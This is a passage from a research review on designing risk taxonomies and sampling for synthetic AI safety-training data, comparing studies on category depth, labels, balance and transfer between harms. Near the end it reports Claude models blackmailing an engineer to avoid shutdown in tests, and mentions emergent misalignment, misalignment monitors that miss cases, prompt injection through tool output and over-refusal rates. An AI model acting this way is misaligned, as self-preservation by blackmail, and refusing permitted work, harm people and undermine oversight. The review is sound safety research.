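Wang, Manole and colleagues (2026), in *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*, compare a dataset with a reference set instead. They separate two faults that a single similarity score mixes together: generated texts may be unlike anything in the reference set (low fidelity), or they may resemble only part of it (low diversity). Let g be the average distance from each generated text to its nearest reference text. Let w be the average distance when the generated texts must be shared out evenly, so that every reference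 text gets its portion, in the cheapest possible way. Then

fidelity = exp(−g/κ) and diversity = exp(−(w − g)/κ)

where κ is the average distance between reference texts. A thousand realistic phishing emails, measured against a reference set that covers all kinds of financial harm, would have a small g and a large w. Fidelity would be high and diversity low.

To test the measure, Wang, Manole and colleagues built seven roughly equal-sized sets of school maths problems by rewriting problems from a standard training set. The sets ranged from about seven originals (0.1% of the training set) with around a thousand rewrites each to about 750 originals (10%) with nine rewrites each. The researchers fine-tuned a small Llama model on each set. The diversity score had a correlation of 0.973 with the model's accuracy on unseen problems, while fidelity had no statistically significant correlation with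 accuracy.

This is close to the trade-off between the number of leaves and the number of scenarios per leaf for a fixed budget. Many starting points with a few variants each did better than a few starting points with many variants. The link between variety and accuracy is much tighter than in TreeSynth's results, probably because all seven sets came from the same procedure and differed mainly in diversity. The analogy with a taxonomy is limited because every original was a real problem that someone had written, whereas a language model that keeps dividing categories can invent implausible ones or ones that repeat their neighbours.

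The measure also requires a reference set, and a developer who already had a complete collection of financial harms would have little need to generate one. Real incidents and expert-written scenarios that the developer has kept out of generation could serve as a partial substitute. The reference set should also match the generated data in style. The researchers had a language model rewrite the whole training set because differences between human and machine wording would have distorted the scores. They also found that the embeddings of their maths problems didn't form clear clusters under any of three common methods, which is another reason to distrust cluster counts for structured tasks.

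### Filters and very narrow leaves

A developer can raise any of these scores by discarding similar scenarios, but at some point the loss of data outweighs the gain in variety. Dynamic Context Evolution uses one filter that discards an idea if its similarity to an earlier one exceeds 0.85. A second filter asks the generating model how likely another model would be to have the same idea, and discards the idea if the answer is 10% or more. Lowering that limit to 5% left only 564 of 1,000 packaging ideas.

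For exam questions, Lingo and Chhajer found that the second filter was too strict. With the filter set to 0.85, a test with five categories had only 54 training examples, and the classifier had an F1 score of 12.7%. At 0.90, it had 164 examples and scored 44.9%. The stricter filter had accepted 919 questions in total, so the five categories probably also had few examples because the model's own labels spread the questions thinly across categories. Strict filtering is likely to remove more scenarios when leaves are narrow, since scenarios from the same narrow leaf are supposed to resemble one another.

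There is some evidence that models generate fewer usable ideas for categories that have few ideas so far. Dynamic Context Evolution rotates between four kinds of prompt. Prompts asking for ideas in the least-filled categories had the lowest acceptance rate, 90.8%, while prompts imposing an unusual constraint, such as packaging that costs nothing to make, had the highest, 98%. The difference is small, and most ideas for the least-filled categories were still usable.

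TreeSynth's illustration shows both problems on a small scale. It prints three problems for the leaf "addition, cookies, bought", and two of them just add two batches of cookies that customers bought. The third is more inventive, with sales that grow over five sessions at a conference café. Two levels up, a problem filed under "addition" has a girl buy 30 stickers and give away 15, so it belongs under subtraction too. The method instructs the model to make categories mutually exclusive, but the problems it generates don't always fit only one category.

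More detail can also make the output worse. *DeepPersona*, a system that writes profiles of imaginary people, reportedly works best with 200 to 250 attributes per profile and gets worse above 300, where the extra ones add noise. Profiles aren't risk categories, and the useful number of attributes for a safety scenario is surely far lower, but one would expect this pattern if a model has to satisfy too many conditions at once.

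A narrow leaf can go wrong in more ways in agent scenarios, because the whole environment has to fit it. "Amount changed after approval" needs an approval in the mailbox, a bill with a different total and a tool that can make the payment. Dividing it further into "amount changed during a phone call" would be useless for an assistant that can't hear calls, and the generating model might invent a transcript to fit the category. NodeSyn, TreeSynth and Dynamic Context Evolution did not test scenarios with tools. AgentDoG generated them, but its overall pass rate doesn't show whether the narrowest leaves failed most often. A developer can check this with little effort by recording, for each leaf, how many scenarios fail the quality checks and how many repeat a decision that another scenario covers.

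## Experiments on trained models: does finer division improve behaviour?

Models trained on data from a deeper taxonomy score higher on some tasks, but researchers have shown this for exam questions and cybersecurity, not for safe conduct. Experiments with safety data have instead changed the category names, the balance between categories or the quality of the examples. For agents, no published study seems to compare a coarse taxonomy with a fine one on a matched budget.

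### Top-level categories against the whole tree

Davidson and colleagues varied depth directly, using a data generator called Simula. They built detailed taxonomies for each subject and generated data from them in five ways.

| Version | Categories sampled | Varied outlines | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Top level only | No | No |
| Local | Top level only | Yes | No |
| Global | All levels | No | No |
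| Local + Global | All levels | Yes | No |
| Full system | All levels | Yes | Yes |

In the versions with outlines, the generating model first outlines one particular item from a combination of categories, and makes about half of the outlines harder. In the other versions, it writes the item directly from the categories. The critic is a further step in which the model checks each item against its requirements and, where there is a right answer, checks the answer too.

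The teacher model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote up to 512,000 examples per dataset. Davidson and colleagues then fine-tuned a small open model, Gemma 3 4B, on samples of different sizes. They repeated each training run with ten random seeds to show how much the results vary by chance, and used the better of two learning rates for each version and size.

The trained models took five kinds of test. Two were about cybersecurity. CTI-MCQ consists of multiple-choice questions on threats, and in CTI-RCM the model reads a description of a software vulnerability and names the type of weakness behind it. The other three were law exams (LEXam), school maths (GSM8k), and questions on maths, physics and computer science in three languages (Global MMLU).

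Sampling from all levels of the taxonomy made the dataset as a whole more varied, and the outlines made each item less like its ten nearest neighbours. Using both gave roughly the sum of the two effects.

Accuracy followed a less regular pattern. On CTI-MCQ, the Local version stopped improving with more data sooner than the versions that used deeper categories. On CTI-RCM, it was much less accurate with 4,000 and 16,000 examples. But using deeper categories without outlines did no better than the baseline on LEXam, and on GSM8k it gained slightly less from additional data. Combining deeper categories with outlines improved accuracy on every dataset and every size.

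Depth may have mattered so much on CTI-RCM because the answers are themselves narrow categories, from a long public list of software weaknesses. A model will have trouble naming a weakness that its training data never mentions. School maths has fewer separate facts of this kind. Safety risks probably include both kinds of problem. An agent may need to see a case like the caterer's £960 bill, while general caution may be enough for most phishing emails.

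Results on LEXam, the law dataset, seem to depend on the teacher's accuracy too. The teacher answered only 57% of the law questions correctly, and the critic rejected 61% of the law items the teacher wrote, compared with 2% to 9% on the other datasets. Davidson and colleagues also split the data by difficulty. On school maths, with 64,000 examples, training on the hardest 40% gave accuracy 10 percentage points higher than training on the easiest 40%. On law, only the easiest 40% helped more as the dataset grew. They suggest that hard examples do damage when the teacher is weak, because it gets more of the answers wrong.

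If that is right, a narrow leaf is useful only when the generating model handles its scenarios correctly. Suppose the model treats a £960 bill as close enough to the approved £900. Its example trajectories will then show an assistant paying the bill, and adding more scenarios for that leaf will reinforce the mistake in training. A broad category could produce the same mistake, but the model would seldom write that scenario.

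The baseline, which used only the top level of the taxonomy, improved the least as the dataset grew, so more data did not make up for the missing depth. On CTI-RCM, the student's accuracy rose from 40% to 65% and then levelled off at around 128,000 examples, close to the teacher's 70%. A finer taxonomy can't improve a student much once its accuracy is close to its teacher's.

Davidson and colleagues repeated the CTI-MCQ experiment with a different optimiser, and again with an open Qwen model as the teacher. The full system still came out ahead, so the result doesn't seem to be a quirk of one setup. It still leaves a good deal open for someone designing a risk taxonomy:

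- The comparison is between one level and all levels together. It doesn't show whether a third or fourth level adds anything to a second.
- The outlines brought in harder items as well as more varied ones, so the gain from combining them with depth may be partly a gain from difficulty.
- The budgets match in examples but not in cost. The baseline needed up to five times fewer model calls per item, so a developer who is short of money could generate up to five times as many baseline examples. Davidson and colleagues reply that training costs much more than generation, which makes a small, good dataset cheaper overall. That may be less true for agents, because every scenario needs a simulated environment and a trajectory with many steps.

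Every test also had a correct answer that the model was trying to give. An agent can recognise that a payment lacks approval and still make it, because the user is in a hurry or because earlier training rewarded finishing the task, and better knowledge of rare cases wouldn't fix that.

### The same examples under finer labels

A finer taxonomy changes both the scenarios the generating model writes and the labels attached to them. Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) tested the labels separately in *AEGIS2.0*. They trained guard models on Nvidia's collection of prompts and chatbot replies, using a taxonomy with 12 core categories, such as violence and self-harm, and nine finer ones, such as fraud, malware and unauthorised advice.

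The nine finer categories came from annotators' notes. When a harmful conversation fitted none of the core categories, the annotator marked it "Other" and described the risk. The researchers later sorted these descriptions into nine groups, so the experiment divided "Other" and left categories such as violence undivided.

Both guard models started from Llama 3.1 8B and were trained on the same conversations with the same safe or unsafe labels. One model's prompt listed only the core categories, and its training answers put every finer risk under "Other". The other model's prompt and training answers used all the categories. Because the conversations were the same, any difference between the models must come from the wording of the category labels and not from wider coverage.

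The table gives F1 scores for telling safe from unsafe text, averaged over three training runs. The models in the last two columns also trained on synthetic examples of a chatbot declining harmful requests.

| Test set | Core | Core plus nine | Core, with refusals | Core plus nine, with refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation, prompts | 0.789 | 0.759 | 0.780 | 0.770 |
| WildGuard, prompts | 0.816 | 0.833 | 0.819 | 0.821 |
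| WildGuard, replies | 0.753 | 0.771 | 0.766 | 0.757 |
| XSTest, replies | 0.789 | 0.847 | 0.886 | 0.883 |
| Average | 0.787 | 0.803 | 0.813 | 0.808 |

Without the refusals, the finer labels raised the average by 0.016, nearly all of it from XSTest. On the other three test sets, the average gain was less than 0.002, because a loss on OpenAI's set almost cancelled out small gains on WildGuard's two.

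Ghosh and colleagues attribute the improvement to the WildGuard data, which contains risks such as phishing and malware that the core categories lack. The drop in performance on OpenAI's set fits this explanation, since its categories (hate, violence, sexual content, self-harm and harassment) were already in the core list. Finer labels may help with the risks they cover and slightly worsen performance on others.

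Adding the refusals reversed the order of the first comparison, which on its own would have led a developer to conclude that finer labels help. The core labels now averaged 0.813 and the longer list 0.808. The refusals also raised the core model's XSTest score from 0.789 to 0.886, so the core model could evidently learn from better examples whatever the finer labels had taught about judging replies.

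The annotators had judged whole conversations, so a harmful request followed by a polite refusal counted as unsafe. When the researchers had three language models judge the replies separately, the average rose from 0.653 to 0.787, more than eight times the gain from finer labels. Longer definitions of the core categories, listing what to allow and forbid, had mixed effects and lengthened each pass through the data from 12 minutes to an hour.

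Seo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy of Comprehensive Safety for Clinical Agents*, tested labels that were finer than their system needed. Their classifier sorts questions to a Korean medical chatbot into 21 classes, which determine whether the chatbot should refuse and what information it needs. They argue that a chatbot has no use for distinguishing nine kinds of hate speech if it will block them all. To check, they trained five small language models once with a single "toxic" class and once with nine, which they merged for scoring.

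The models trained with one class got 85% of all the test questions right on average, against 81% for those trained with nine. The nine-class models recognised more of the toxic questions (95% against 90%) but fewer of the others (74% against 83%). These differences may not come from the finer division itself, because the nine-class models also trained on 900 toxic examples instead of 100. Toxic questions made up 31% of their training data, compared with 5% for the one-class models. A classifier trained on so many toxic questions will tend to label other questions toxic too, however many classes it has.

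Image recognition researchers studied label granularity long before anyone trained tool-using agents. *Understanding the Impact of Label Granularity on CNN-based Image Classification* (2019) reported that networks trained on narrow labels such as "Persian cat" became better at recognising the broad class "cat". In *What Makes ImageNet Good for Transfer Learning?*, Huh, Agrawal and Efros (2016) found that most ways of dividing a fixed number of photographs into classes had little effect on how useful the network was for other tasks. This work is mainly of historical interest here because it used existing photographs, whereas a risk taxonomy determines which scenarios are generated.

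### Balance between categories

Once a developer has a set of categories, they must decide how many examples to take from each. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, studied this for chatbots that lose some of their safety training when developers fine-tune them on harmless data. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary instructions and added between 50 and 1,000 safety examples, drawn either at random or evenly from 14 categories of harm.

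A separate model scored the chatbot's answers to 700 harmful prompts on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 4 (severely harmful). With no safety examples, the average score was 2.37. The last column of the table covers even samples in which every example shows a refusal of a harmful request.

| Safety examples added | Random | Even | Even, refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.13 | 2.07 |
| 100 | 1.84 | 1.82 | 1.59 |
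| 150 | 1.48 | 1.32 | 1.19 |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 500 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Sampling evenly across categories helped most at 150 examples, or about 11 per category. The margins of error at that size are ±0.11 for random sampling and ±0.06 for even sampling, so the ranges barely overlap. On a second benchmark, SALAD-Bench, attacks succeeded 23.4% of the time with even sampling and 27.4% with random sampling. By 500 examples the advantage had disappeared, presumably because a random sample of that size includes enough of the rarer harms.

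The effect was modest even at its largest. Going from 150 to 250 random examples lowered the score by 0.53, or about 0.005 per example. At that rate, balancing 150 examples had roughly the same effect as adding 30 more at random. But more safety data also made the chatbot refuse more harmless requests, so a developer may prefer 150 balanced examples to a larger random set.

At 100 examples, balance made almost no difference, while choosing only refusals lowered the score by a further 0.23. What an example teaches the model to do can evidently matter more than which category it comes from. The preference for refusals doesn't transfer directly to agents, because an office assistant that refuses to process invoices is safe but useless. For an agent, the corresponding choice might be between trajectories that abandon the task and trajectories that hold back one payment and finish the rest.

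Pham and colleagues also tried picking the most typical examples in each category, those closest to the category's average embedding. With 150 examples, the score was 1.23, better than either random or ordinary even sampling. With 500, it was 0.71, worse than both. They ran this version only once at each size, so some of the drop may be due to chance, but it is consistent with the results for Simula's outlines. A few typical scenarios are a good start for a category, but further training needs more varied ones.

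The experiment tests balance, not depth, because it used the same 14 categories throughout. Pham and colleagues leave finer subcategories for future work. If "financial harm" were one of the 14, sampling evenly across categories would guarantee about 11 financial examples out of 150, but all 11 could be about phishing. Dividing the category and sampling evenly from its subcategories would prevent that, but the experiment doesn't show whether it would make the model safer.

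Uneven class sizes can work better than equal ones. Seo and colleagues trained their classifiers on 10,500 questions, either with 500 in each class or in the uneven proportions of the full dataset. Accuracy was about the same, but the models trained on uneven data did better on a measure of how well they ranked questions by likelihood. The uneven set had more examples of two common classes that the models often confused, medical questions and irrelevant requests. Doubling the uneven data improved every measure. For safety training, this suggests giving more scenarios to leaves that the agent often confuses, such as a valid approval and one that covers a different payment.

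### A thousand examples in eight categories

A short list of categories can work well if the examples are good. *STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) is a safety dataset for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. It has only eight categories and 1,000 examples, an average of 125 per category.

The researchers began with about 530,000 harmful requests from 18 existing sources, and removing duplicates left 40,961. For each category, they wrote a policy setting out what a model should refuse and how. DeepSeek-R1 then answered every request while reasoning about the relevant policy. GPT-4o graded the results for safety, use of the right policy and sound reasoning, and only 2,368 got full marks on all three. The researchers cut these to 1,000 by repeatedly removing examples whose category and source were both overrepresented.

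Fine-tuning on these examples raised the average safety rate of five models by 40 percentage points across four benchmarks. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, rose from 35.8% to 90.3%, and the largest, with 32 billion, rose from 68.4% to 96.1%. Reasoning ability fell by about one point on average.

Diversity was one of the three principles behind the dataset, but the experiments that take it apart test the other two, reasoning about policies and strict filtering. For the model with 7 billion parameters, the results were as follows:

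| Training data | Average safety rate |
|---|---|
| None | 45.4% |
| 1,000 examples from an earlier dataset, SafeChain | 67.1% |
| All 40,000 SafeChain examples | 70.6% |
| 1,000 STAR-1 examples with middling grades | 83.9% |
| 1,000 STAR-1 examples with top grades | 93.3% |
| The same top-graded examples without the reasoning | 79.2% |

Using forty times as much SafeChain data added 3.5 points, while training on higher-graded examples added 9.4 and keeping the reasoning added 14.1. The researchers didn't train on 1,000 top-graded examples from a single category, or from 64, so we don't know how much the eight categories contributed.

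Any advantage of a finer taxonomy would also be hard to detect on these benchmarks. The three largest models already scored 100% on StrongREJECT, a set of requests that models should refuse. Harmful requests to a chatbot usually call for the same response, so broad categories may well be enough. But in the office assistant's approval problems, the user's request is legitimate and the right response depends on details in the mailbox.

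Training for refusal also increased over-refusal. Wang, Tu and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the harmful requests as harmless ones with a similar structure. Adding up to 915 of these to the training data raised the average rate at which two models properly answered borderline but harmless questions from 68.9% to 78.1%, but lowered their safety rate from 94.0% to 90.3%. Part of a fixed budget may therefore be better used for harmless counterparts to existing leaves than for new leaves.

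### Training sets for agents

Recent projects that train agents for safety use risk taxonomies, but their experiments vary things other than the taxonomy. In *RUBAS*, Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) generated tasks by combining risk categories, risk patterns and tool sets. Their training set has 2,353 tasks (2,000 harmful, 235 ambiguous and 118 harmless) and draws on 82 environments and 805 tools. Their experiments compared ways of rewarding the agent during reinforcement learning.

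One reward followed a simple rule, such as refusing and calling no tools when a task is harmful. Another came from a general guard model. The third used a rubric written for each task, which separately scored the agent's choice of tools, the inputs it gave them, its reply and its helpfulness. Qwen3-8B's average risk score over four benchmarks was 52.7% before training. It fell to 26.0% with the guard model, 24.2% with the rule and 15.9% with the rubric.

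The taxonomy was the same each time, so the reward alone accounted for a difference of up to 10 points. On the larger Qwen3-14B, training with the rubric scored less than two points higher than training with the rule. A comparison of taxonomies would have to keep the training method fixed, and its result could depend on that method. For example, an agent can't learn the difference between paying £900 and paying £960 from a reward that only distinguishes refusing from not refusing, however many leaves the scenarios came from.

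Loye and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on safe trajectories without reinforcement learning. The model's average risk fell to 39.1%, but its failure rate on InjecAgent, a test of malicious instructions hidden in tool output, rose from 5.5% to 21.9%. The average can therefore improve while one kind of harm gets much worse. Comparisons of coarse and fine taxonomies should report results for each kind of harm as well as the average.

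*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses a taxonomy of just five hazard families for agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. The researchers kept 460 trajectories from 914 risky tasks, an average of 92 per family. In each, the agent recognised the risk and still completed the original task safely. They added 81 refusals and 2,199 ordinary successes, and studied which types of trajectory produced the gains.

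*StepGuard* (2026), a guard model that can judge both single actions and whole trajectories, also uses a short list of eight sources of risk and one harmless category. Its 7,000 training examples are split equally between safe and unsafe, and between single steps and full trajectories. *AgentDoG 1.5* tracks finer categories by monitoring combinations of its three labels, which shows when one combination has become too common even if each label looks balanced by itself.

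No published study seems to compare the behaviour of agents trained on scenarios from a coarse taxonomy with that of agents trained on the same number from a fine one. The closest work on depth in safety data is by Rashid and colleagues. The third level of their taxonomy made test questions harder for existing models, but they did not train a model on those questions.

Such a study would need to be fairly large. Suppose the office assistant mishandles 20% of test scenarios after training on broad categories and 17% after training on fine ones. The developer would need about 2,600 test scenarios for each version of the agent to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Using the same scenarios for both versions would reduce the number, perhaps by a lot. The developer would also have to train each version several times, because results depend on which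 examples are drawn. In the experiments by Pham and colleagues, random samples of 150 examples gave noticeably different results between runs.

Future experiments should also use stronger models, because the models in all of these training experiments are small, and several were already old by late 2026. The gains from STAR-1 shrank steadily with model size, from 54.5 points for the smallest model to 27.7 for the largest. A capable agent may already handle most of what a broad category covers, in which case training would mainly need to teach the rare cases in narrow leaves. Or it may generalise so well from a few scenarios that the division hardly matters.

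The table compares the main training experiments.

| Study | What varied | What the researchers measured | Result | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues | Top-level categories or all levels, with or without varied outlines | Accuracy on cybersecurity, law, maths and science questions | Depth alone did not help on LEXam; depth with outlines helped on every dataset | Whether depth makes conduct safer, or which depth is best |
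| Ghosh and colleagues | Labels for the same examples: 12 core categories, or those plus nine finer ones | Guard model's F1 score | 0.787 for core and 0.803 for finer labels; 0.813 and 0.808 after adding refusals | The effect of new scenarios, or how an agent would behave |
| Seo and colleagues | One toxic class or nine | Accuracy of a classifier for medical chatbot questions | 85% with one class, 81% with nine | The effect of labels alone, since the nine-class models had nine times as many toxic examples |
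| Pham and colleagues | Random or even sampling from 14 categories | Harmfulness of a chatbot's answers, from 0 to 4 | 1.48 for random and 1.32 for even sampling with 150 examples; 0.64 for both with 500 | The effect of dividing the 14 categories further |
| Wang, Tu and colleagues | Quality of examples and presence of reasoning, with eight categories | Safety rate on four chatbot benchmarks | Average rise of 40 points with 1,000 examples | Whether more or fewer categories would do better |
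| Loye and colleagues | Training method, with one taxonomy | Average risk score on four agent benchmarks | For Qwen3-8B, from 52.7% to between 15.9% and 39.1%, depending on the method | Any effect of the taxonomy |

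## Evidence from transfer between kinds of harm

The calculations about sparse leaves assumed that a scenario teaches an agent only about its own leaf. If practice with one kind of harm also improves conduct on others, a developer can leave out many narrow leaves and lose little. Otherwise, training won't improve the agent's behaviour on any harm the taxonomy omits.

Even a little transfer between kinds of harm can make it much less important for each risk to have its own leaf. Suppose the developer spreads 1,000 scenarios over 64 leaves, about 16 each, and a scenario from any other leaf is worth a fraction t of one from the leaf itself. The agent then has the equivalent of 16 + 984t scenarios for each risk in the taxonomy, and 1,000t for a risk that the taxonomy omits. If t is 0.1, these totals are about 114 and 100, so giving a risk its own leaf hardly matters. If t is 0.01, they are about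 26 and 10, so a risk with its own leaf gets more than twice as much effective practice. Real transfer varies between leaves, since practice with expired approvals probably helps with changed amounts more than practice with phishing does.

The argument from transfer to a shallower taxonomy needs four premises:

1. Training on some kinds of harm improves a model's conduct on kinds it has not practised.
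2. The improvement is nearly as large as the same number of examples of those other kinds would have produced.
3. This holds for an agent's mistakes with tools, permissions and plans, as well as for refusing harmful requests.
4. Narrow leaves bring no other benefit to training, such as harder or more varied scenarios.

If all four are true, a few broad categories are enough for training. The fourth is already doubtful, because Rashid and colleagues got slightly harder questions from a third level of categories. The evidence on the other three is mixed, and it is much stronger for chatbots than for agents.

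### One mechanism behind many harmful answers

Some of the evidence comes from studying models' parameters, the numbers they learn in training. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, collected harmful answers from open models whose safeguards they had bypassed. They scored each parameter by how much it contributed to those answers, then set the highest-scoring ones to zero, except those that ordinary tasks also needed. This removed only 0.0005% to 0.001% of the parameters, or about 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion.

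The pruned models gave far fewer harmful answers and kept most of their general ability. In one test, the researchers weakened the safeguards by fine-tuning on harmless data, then scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 (harmless) to 1. The smallest model averaged 0.300 without pruning and 0.036 with it. The largest model's average fell less, from 0.224 to 0.153.

Orgad and colleagues tested for transfer between five categories: malware, physical harm, privacy violations, adult content and hate speech. For each pair, they removed any example that belonged to both categories, such as a request for malware that steals personal data, and ran the test only if at least 50 examples remained. They then picked the parameters using examples from one category and measured the effect on the other. Harmful answers fell substantially for almost every pair. The parameters for different harms also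 overlapped considerably, but hardly at all with those for trivia questions.

This makes transfer plausible, because training against one kind of harm could change parameters that the model also uses for other kinds. But the finding shows only that models need these parameters to produce harmful answers. Orgad and colleagues don't claim to have found the whole mechanism, and they didn't test whether training a model on one category improves its behavior on another.

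The mechanism also doesn't cover all misconduct. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on one kind of bad advice starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations. Pruning the parameters used for harmful answers did not prevent this. The bad behaviour depended on a different set of parameters, which was again largely the same across kinds of bad advice. An assistant that overlooks the extra £60 on the caterer's bill may not be using either set.

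The pruned models also refused harmless questions about financial advice more often, so caution that transfers between harms may increase over-refusal.

### Training with one kind of harm left out

Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, tested whether safety training on one kind of harm transfers to others. They first trained Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, to follow instructions, without any safety training. The resulting model gave harmful answers to 92% of the requests they took from HarmBench, a standard safety test. They then fine-tuned copies of it on 500 ordinary examples and 500 safety examples. The safety examples covered all the main kinds of harm for some copies, and only harassment or only illegal activity for others.

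A larger model wrote the safe answers by criticising and revising harmful drafts to follow a constitution, a short list of principles. The researchers ran the experiment with four constitutions, based on consequences, duties, virtues and obedience to humans. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers, averaged over the four constitutions.

| Kind of request | No safety training | All kinds of harm | Harassment only | Illegal activity only |
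|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | 98 | 10 | 39 | 9 |
| Cybercrime | 89 | 12 | 32 | 15 |
| Harassment | 86 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Illegal activity | 93 | 7 | 16 | 10 |
| Misinformation | 91 | 9 | 27 | 20 |
| Other harmful content | 96 | 3 | 9 | 8 |
| Overall | 92 | 9 | 25 | 13 |

Only two of these combinations test transfer cleanly. Two language models checked 700 candidate harassment examples for chemical or biological content, and the researchers removed the two examples the models flagged. The same kind of check found no misinformation in the illegal-activity examples.

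Harassment training lowered the rate of harmful answers about chemical and biological topics from 98% to 39%, and illegal-activity training lowered the rate for misinformation from 91% to 20%. These reductions were about two-thirds and six-sevenths as large as those from training on all kinds of harm. The first premise therefore holds here, but the second is less well supported, because narrow training left about four times as many harmful answers as broad training did on chemical and biological topics, and about twice as many on misinformation.

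Illegal-activity training seems to work even better on chemical and biological requests, where it matched broad training. But the researchers had not removed chemical and biological requests from the illegal-activity examples, and the two categories overlap. For example, one of the chemical and biological questions they published is about where to buy party drugs.

Training on all kinds of harm also doesn't seem to have made models less safe within individual categories. Models trained this way gave harmful answers to 4% of harassment requests, against 6% for models whose 500 safety examples were all about harassment. For illegal activity, the figures were 7% and 10%. These differences are small, and the test has only 21 harassment requests, but spending all 500 examples on one category clearly brought no large benefit even in that category. This is consistent with Pham and colleagues' finding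 that balance between categories stops mattering at a few hundred examples. A developer can therefore cover every top-level category without giving up much safety in any of them. This experiment didn't test whether those categories should be divided further.

The constitution also had a large effect. After training on harassment, the rate of harmful answers about misinformation was 9% with the constitution based on virtues and 52% with the one based on obedience. Transfer may depend as much on the reasons given in the training examples as on the categories of harm they come from.

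These results probably overstate the transfer that an agent developer could expect. The model started with almost no safety training, so a general habit of refusing requests that sound harmful would have lowered every figure in the table. That habit wouldn't help with the caterer's bill, which doesn't sound harmful.

Weaker evidence comes from *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a filter for fine-tuning data. The researchers train one copy of a model on harmful answers and another on useful ones. The filter discards tokens (short pieces of text) to which the harmful copy assigns a relatively high probability and the useful copy a low one. In one experiment, the harmful copy's training data contained no privacy violations, but the researchers added some to the data to be filtered.

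A model fine-tuned on the filtered data complied with 53% of harmful requests on one safety test and 77% on another, compared with 88% and 95% without the filter. Li and colleagues conclude that the filter transfers to categories it has not seen. But both tests cover many kinds of harm, and the fine-tuning dataset already had about 22,000 harmful examples before the researchers added the privacy violations. Much of the gain could come from harms the filter had already seen. A comparison with a filter that had seen privacy violations would have settled this.

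### When a detector fails to transfer

*Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) reports a detection result that seems at first to show how badly transfer can fail. The paper presents a monitor that looks for emergent misalignment while a model is being fine-tuned. The monitor measures how far the model's internal activity has shifted along seven traits, such as honesty and power-seeking, and uses the shift to predict how often the model would give misaligned answers. It raises an alarm if the prediction is above 6%.

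The researchers calibrated the monitor on checkpoints (copies of a model saved during fine-tuning) whose behaviour they had already measured. When they left all three datasets of harmful advice out of the calibration and tested the monitor on those, it missed 7.6% of the dangerous checkpoints. When they also left out a dataset of reckless advice about extreme sports, it missed 68%.

The results for each model suggest why:

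| Model | Dangerous checkpoints for calibration | Missed | Dangerous checkpoints without extreme sports | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29 | 5.1% | 3 | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 98 | 1.0% | 65 | 1.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8 | 31.7% | 0 | 100% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29 | 6.5% | 0 | 100% |

Without the sports data, the monitors for Qwen and Gemma had no dangerous examples to train on, and Llama's had three. Mistral's still had 65, from insecure code and compliance with harmful requests, and it detected harmful advice almost perfectly without training on any. So the monitor could transfer between quite different subjects if its training data included enough dangerous examples of some kind.

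Nghiem and colleagues more cautiously call coverage an important explanation but not an isolated cause, because removing a dataset changes the mix of data as well as the number of dangerous examples. The experiment also tested a detector, and a trained agent might respond differently to missing data. Still, it gives developers a reason to count failures as well as scenarios. If an agent already handles every scenario in a leaf correctly, a detector trained on its trajectories gets no examples of failure from that leaf.

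### From answering questions to using tools

The best evidence about agents comes from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which describes how the company dealt with models that took harmful actions in fictional tests, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The vast majority of Claude 4's training in good conduct had used ordinary chat, without tools. That had been enough for earlier models, which people mostly used for chat, but it didn't prevent harmful actions by agents. Zhang and colleagues similarly found models that refused harmful questions but carried out harmful tasks.

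The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of situations much like the tests. In each one, an assistant with a strong goal could reach it unethically but doesn't. The average rate of misconduct on three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data. But training on situations like the tests did not reduce misconduct in separate automated audits.

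Training worked better with conversations in which a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice and the assistant talks it through without using tools. A model trained on three million tokens of these conversations did as well on the tests as one trained on 85 million tokens of test-like situations, and it did better on an older version of the audit.

This is transfer from chat to agents, and it counts against writing ever more scenarios close to a known failure. It is weaker evidence for using fewer categories, because the two datasets differed in much more than breadth. The quality of the answers mattered most. In one step, a model rewrote each answer to fit Claude's constitution, which is much longer than the documents of Del Pinal and colleagues. Without that step, the rate of misconduct was 19%, nearly as high as before training. The researchers also divided a subject to get variety,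 as a risk taxonomy does, but they divided principles instead of harms. They split the constitution into sections and wrote prompts for each.

Two other changes also carried over to agents. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories of well-behaved AIs lowered the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In reinforcement learning, Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions to chat environments and varied the system prompts. Misconduct by agents fell substantially, even though the tools did not help with the users' requests. A developer with scenarios for 20 leaves might therefore gain more from varying the tools and system prompts in those scenarios than from adding a twenty-first leaf.

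All these tests measure whether an agent will do something it could recognise as wrong. Many failures in office work are different. The assistant might misread its accounting tool's output and miss the change from £900 to £960. It might treat its permission to make payments as approval for this one. Or it might plan badly and pay before reading the manager's message about the bill. Good principles help only if the agent notices it has a decision to make, and learning to compare totals probably does little to improve the order in which it acts.

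A direct test would train an agent on, say, phishing and payment approvals, and then test it on customer billing. Nobody seems to have published one. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) is a partial substitute, because it puts recent models into newly written situations. In one, an agent at an AI company has objected to an experiment, and the project leader has overruled it and restricted its right to post messages.

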